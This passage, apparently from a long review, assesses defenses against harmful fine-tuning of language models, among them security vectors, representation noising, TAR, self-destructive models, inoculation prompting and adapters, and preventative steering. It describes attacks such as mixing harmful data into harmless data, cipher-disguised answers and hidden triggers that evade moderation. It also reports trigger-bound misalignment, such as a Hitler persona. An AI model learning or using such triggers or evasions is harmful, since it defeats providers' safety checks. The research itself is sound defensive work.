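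The size of each step seems to matter more than the total amount of training. Measured as learning rate times number of examples, the total was almost four times as large for the attack with 10,000 examples at the lowest rate as for the one with 1,000 examples at the highest. Yet the first attack left the score at 0.08, while the second raised it to 0.52. If the vector slowed harmful learning by a fixed factor, the longer attack should have done more damage. Rosati and colleagues used only one random seed, but their result fits the Fudan group's guess that a vector fails when the backbone moves too far from the state the vector was trained on.

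Their version of the method left out min-min optimization, the phase that prepares the vector for changes in the backbone's weights, because they could not find the details in the paper. The preprint's appendix contained only a one-sentence placeholder, and the details did not appear until the 2024 paper. They also trained the vector for one pass over 10,000 examples instead of thirty passes over 100, so training covered more harmful text in total but used each answer only once.

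But the test also favored the defense, because the vector was trained on the same examples that the attacker later used. The test therefore doesn't measure generalization, and unfamiliar data can't explain the failures at higher learning rates. The missing min-min phase may well explain some of them, since omitting it also weakened protection in the Fudan group's own experiments. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because the preprint reported a weakness at high learning rates even with min-min.

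The learning rates in the two papers can't be compared directly because the papers use different optimizers. The Fudan vector worked at 0.001, while the outside version failed at 0.00008, less than a tenth of that. Rosati and colleagues used Adam, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. The Fudan group trained the backbone with Adafactor, which in its standard form also multiplies the learning rate by the typical size of the weights. If that size is around 0.02, a rate of 0.001 moves each weight by about 0.00002 per step, slightly less than the lowest rate in the outside test, at which the vector held. The rate of 0.005 that caused trouble in the preprint becomes about 0.0001, slightly more than the highest rate in the outside test, at which the vector mostly failed.

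By this rough conversion, the two groups found the same limit, provided that Adafactor's scaling was switched on. The Fudan paper does not specify whether it was.

### How far to trust the numbers

A harmful rate of 0 percent on 100 instructions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, which would matter for a service with many users. With so small a sample, the difference between 20 and 24 percent on the plain model could easily be chance, but the difference between 24 and 78 could not. The Fudan group reports no repeated runs and used one automatic judge, GPT-3.5, for both the harm ratings and MT-Bench. The harm ratings are probably not the weakest part of the evaluation, because Rosati and colleagues found that their classifier and a GPT-4-family judge with the same rating scheme ranked answers similarly, with a correlation of 0.77.

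The 2024 paper contains contradictory figures. For the chat model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples without a defense, the harmful rate is 73 percent in the main results and 30 percent in the comparison with other defenses, although the harmful score is 4.28 in both. For the plain model fine-tuned on LIMA and 100 harmful examples, the rate is 74 percent in the main results and 58 percent in the test that removes parts of the method. With the vector attached, those rates are 22 and 29 percent, respectively.

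These look like copying errors. The 30 and 29 match the same runs' rates on the hateful-speech test, in the next column of the main results. The 58 is the hateful-speech rate for the run with 1,000 harmful examples. A mean rating of 4.28 is also barely possible if only 30 percent of answers were rated 5, since nearly all the others would have to be rated 4. The figures in the main results are therefore more likely to be right, but the method has a large advantage with either set.

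Most of the harm figures for the defended chat model match the preprint's to the second decimal place, even though the 2024 paper describes a vector trained for ten passes instead of thirty, with the KL term added, and profiles written by GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues may have reused the earlier results. If so, the perfect scores on the chat model come from the preprint's version of the method, and the evidence for the revised version comes mainly from the plain model and the appendices. The limitations section also seems out of date, since it lists only the Llama 2 series as tested, while an appendix covers Mistral and Qwen.

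The Fudan tests used only models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. Ham and colleagues measured gradients on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their results support the idea behind the method. However, gradients alone don't show how often a fine-tuned model will give harmful answers.

The evidence for larger models is indirect. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure of attaching, freezing and removing an adapter in nine experiments with models of up to 70 billion parameters, but trained a second adapter on the task instead of training the backbone. The basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits, including hate speech and a tendency to flatter the user. However, it weakened the wanted trait more than some simpler methods did, and the confidence intervals were too wide to tell how large its overall advantage was.

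## Where do security vectors stand in research on fine-tuning?

Releasing a security vector with an open-weight model doesn't make the model harder to corrupt, because an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model without it. When Rosati and colleagues independently tested the defense, they had to attach the vector themselves during the attack, which a real attacker would not do.

Customers of a hosted service cannot leave the adapter off, but they still choose the data. Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that mix a small share of harmful examples into harmless data, or hide the harmful behavior behind a trigger so that a provider's moderation tools miss it. Disguised examples could be harder to stop than the openly harmful ones in the Fudan tests, because an adapter lowers the errors only on answers it has learned to predict. For example, a customer might keep the errors large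 by writing the harmful answers in a cipher. The Fudan group did not test answers disguised this way.

### Defenses built into the weights

A developer who releases a model's weights has to build the protection into them. Security vectors can't be used this way because they keep the gradients small by making harmful answers likely, and a model released in that state would already be harmful. Built-in defenses therefore try to make it hard for an attacker to train harmful behavior into the released model.

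Representation noising, the method that Rosati and colleagues proposed, trains the model before release on a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha \, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta \, \ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text and keeps the model useful. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, subtracted so that training raises it. The noise term pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text toward random noise. In the outside test, raising the harmful loss alone stopped working under stronger attacks, probably because the activations still held the information needed to recover the harmful behavior.

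Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train against simulated attacks. Their method, TAR, fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how safe the result is, and adjusts the original weights to make that result safer:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}} \big[ L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

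The min-min phase of a security vector also simulates fine-tuning, but uses the simulation to fit a removable adapter. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. After 26 different attacks, a protected Llama-3-8B averaged 35.2 percent accuracy, compared with 70.5 percent for the unprotected model and 25 percent for guessing. Even before any attack, the protection lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

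Another approach lets the attacker train the model but makes the training ruin it. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their version SEAM. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless data. SEAM adds the term

$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \cos\big(g_a(\theta), g_b(\theta)\big),$$

and lowering it turns the two gradients in opposite directions, so that a step toward harmful answers is also a step away from general competence. Wang and colleagues report that weak attacks leave the model refusing and strong ones reduce it to gibberish. The defense itself costs little, with the average on four standard tests slipping from 51.6 to 50.8 percent. CTRAP, published at ACL 2026, is similar. As Wang and colleagues describe it, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to produce a fixed token after such a step.

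*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, intervenes even earlier, by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A short fine-tuning run cannot uncover knowledge that the model never learned. But filtering is better suited to dangerous knowledge than to behavior such as insults, which needs no special knowledge.

Built-in defenses have performed worse in independent tests than in the papers that introduced them. Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 work on harmful fine-tuning, also led *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined representation noising and TAR. The team reran the original attacks on representation noising with the original code, changing only how the training data was shuffled in each of five runs. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the protected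 model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR also failed under some random seeds. The advantage of representation noising over security vectors in the outside test is therefore less certain than it looked.

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, comes with seven defenses, including TAR. It leaves out representation noising, SEAM and CTRAP, as well as security vectors, which fall outside its focus on attackers with full access to the weights. The researchers applied each defense to three models with 8 billion parameters and then searched for the attack settings that did the most harm. None of the seven withstood the full-strength attacks. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.79 with TAR and 0.85 without it. TAR had no effect on the other two models.

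SDD, which tries to degrade the quality of a model's answers under harmful training, stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. This casts doubt on self-destructive models generally, because TamperBench ignores attacks that damage general knowledge too much, so a model that reliably collapsed would have passed. SEAM might do better, but an attacker who can try forty settings has a fair chance of finding one that avoids the collapse.

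Some defenses helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the harmfulness of the plain Llama-3-8B was still 0.41. This attack resembles a customer's slightly contaminated dataset more than a determined attacker's work, so a company that hosts fine-tuning might combine a built-in defense with a security vector.

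### Prompts and activation vectors

Unwanted learning also happens without an attacker. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Filtering the data helps little when the same examples show both wanted and unwanted traits. The model must then learn the wanted trait without the unwanted one, which is called selective learning. In October 2025, two groups working on this problem published the same remedy, which resembles a security vector but consists of words.

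In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school math problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn only the capitals, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered other questions in English and still often used capitals. Their explanation, which is close to the small-gradient argument, is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change in general. An instruction unrelated to the unwanted trait did not work.

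Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts protect better when they bring out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training. Across four tests, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The harmful adapter that Ham and colleagues used similarly protected well only when it made the model thoroughly harmful. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens as training goes on, as one would expect if inoculation slows the unwanted learning without stopping it.

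A prompt can only bring out behavior that the model is willing and able to produce. This is a serious limitation for harmful fine-tuning, because a safety-aligned model may refuse the inoculation prompt too. Preventative steering avoids the problem by acting on the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. Researchers first find a direction $v$ in activation space that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. During fine-tuning they add it to the activations $h$ at one layer,

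$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v,$$

where $c$ sets the strength, and afterwards they stop adding it. With the trait already supplied, the weights have less reason to encode it.

Earlier tests of preventative steering checked whether the model kept its general knowledge, but not whether it still refused harmful requests. In November 2026, Tang, Murillo and colleagues checked both on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned each model on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), and raised $c$ from 0 to 3. The score on a general-knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs, but refusals changed far more. On the hallucination data, steering cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 61 to 22 percent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 72 to 4 percent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However,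 hallucination stayed at 70 percent or above on every model.

That side effect is welcome, and much of it may come from steering counteracting the damage that the hallucination data did to refusals. With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the safety tests gave conflicting results. For example, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 percent on one test, while another showed no change. Each figure comes from a single run. Even so, the audit gives providers good reason to test refusals separately whenever they use a temporary intervention of this kind, including a security vector designed to prevent something other than harmful answers.

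### Inoculation adapters

In June 2026, Riché and colleagues described a method that, like the Fudan group's, attaches an adapter for the unwanted trait, freezes it and later discards it. They present the method as an extension of inoculation prompting and do not cite the Fudan paper.

Since a second adapter learns the task in place of the backbone, a layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + B_u A_u x + B A x$$

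during task training, where $B_u A_u$ is the frozen adapter for the unwanted trait and only $B$ and $A$ change. The deployed model keeps $W_0$ and $BA$. There is no min-min phase, and the group trained most of its frozen adapters on about 5,000 examples, compared with 100 for a security vector.

Two variants add gates, which learn how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each token. The gate is

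$$g(x) = \sigma(Wx + b),$$

a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the adapter's $r$ components, and the adapter's contribution becomes $B_u(g(x) \odot A_u x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. All the gates start half open. In the complementary version, the task adapter gets the weight $1 - g(x)$, so it does more of the work wherever the frozen adapter does less.

The group tested the methods in nine setups, each pairing a wanted trait with an unwanted one.

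| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | All capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Emergent misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
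| Qwen3-32B | Advertising | Emergent misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, without chat training | All capitals | Sycophancy |

In the last three rows, where a prompt fails to bring out the unwanted trait, inoculation prompting did badly and the adapters did well. In the cipher setup, the model saw French only in encoded form, but with an inoculation adapter it learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher. The hate-speech setup is the closest to the Fudan group's problem, because the model refuses to produce hate speech when asked but can learn it from data.

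The Gemma setup also offers a way around a problem security vectors had on the plain Llama-2 model, where the adapter apparently learned to follow instructions as well as to be harmful. Riché and colleagues first trained a temporary adapter to follow instructions and kept it attached while they trained the sycophancy adapter, so this second round of training was less likely to teach instruction-following too.

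A control experiment tested whether the content of the frozen adapter matters. An adapter filled with random numbers, scaled to the same overall size, gave no protection. One trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection in several setups, but much less than the right one, and it also reduced the wanted trait. The right adapter also lowered the initial training loss in most setups. These results support the basic explanation, but the unrelated adapter's partial effect suggests that something else contributes. The model may learn to show a trait only while the adapter is present, whatever the adapter does.

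The gates recovered some of the wanted learning that was lost with the basic adapter. Averaged over the nine setups, the simple gate preserved about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. The complementary gate preserved about as much of the wanted trait as undefended fine-tuning, but suppressed the unwanted one only about as strongly as preventative steering. The confidence intervals are wide, but if anything the comparison favored the older methods, because the researchers picked the best of three prompts or steering vectors for some setups but used the first adapter they trained.

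### Hidden triggers

A model that behaves well once the inoculation is gone may still have learned the unwanted trait and tied it to some cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found many such cases in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that normally leads it to take on the persona of Hitler, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a prompt, most of the resulting models called themselves Hitler in 1 percent of answers or fewer, compared with 31 percent for models trained without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, the figure was close to 100 percent. Some models also called themselves Hitler when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, a much narrower range of prompts triggered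 the persona.

Diluting bad data with good data can have a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 90 percent insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 25 percent of its answers were misaligned when a prompt asked it to format them like code. A provider that runs only standard safety tests would miss this misalignment.

One response is to train the model to show the wanted trait everywhere, but not the unwanted one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5 percent of examples that showed only the wanted trait, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt. The unwanted trait then leaked less in all six setups, though on average still more than after training on clean data alone. The method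 depends on identifying clean examples reliably, because mistaking bad examples for clean ones increased the leakage substantially. Security vectors and inoculation adapters don't require this sorting.

Riché and colleagues argue that adapters have a more basic advantage, because if the model ties the unwanted trait to the adapter, discarding the adapter removes the cue and users can't restore it with a prompt. They tested this in three setups where inoculation prompting leaves triggers, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or covered the same subject. The basic adapter produced no new triggers. The simple gate left some weak ones in one setup, and the complementary gate left clear ones in two, although these were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

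The researchers also had an AI auditor search for triggers in two of the setups. The auditor held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model, and the researchers then tried the most damaging prompts on all the models. These prompts did not make the models trained with the basic adapter or the simple gate significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence, which seems right, since a failed search can't rule out a trigger. An adapter works by changing the model's activations, and some unusual prompt might change them in a similar way.

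These experiments support the mechanism that inoculation adapters share with security vectors, but they do not test the Fudan implementation. Riché and colleagues also looked for a different kind of failure, in which a prompt brings out the unwanted trait without asking for it. Prompts that asked for the trait could still bring it out after training with any of their adapters and, to a lesser extent, after training on clean data. They suspect that any method of fine-tuning wears away some refusals. Explicit requests are the central case for a security vector, because it must prevent the model from complying with harmful ones. The Fudan group tested such requests but did not search for hidden triggers.
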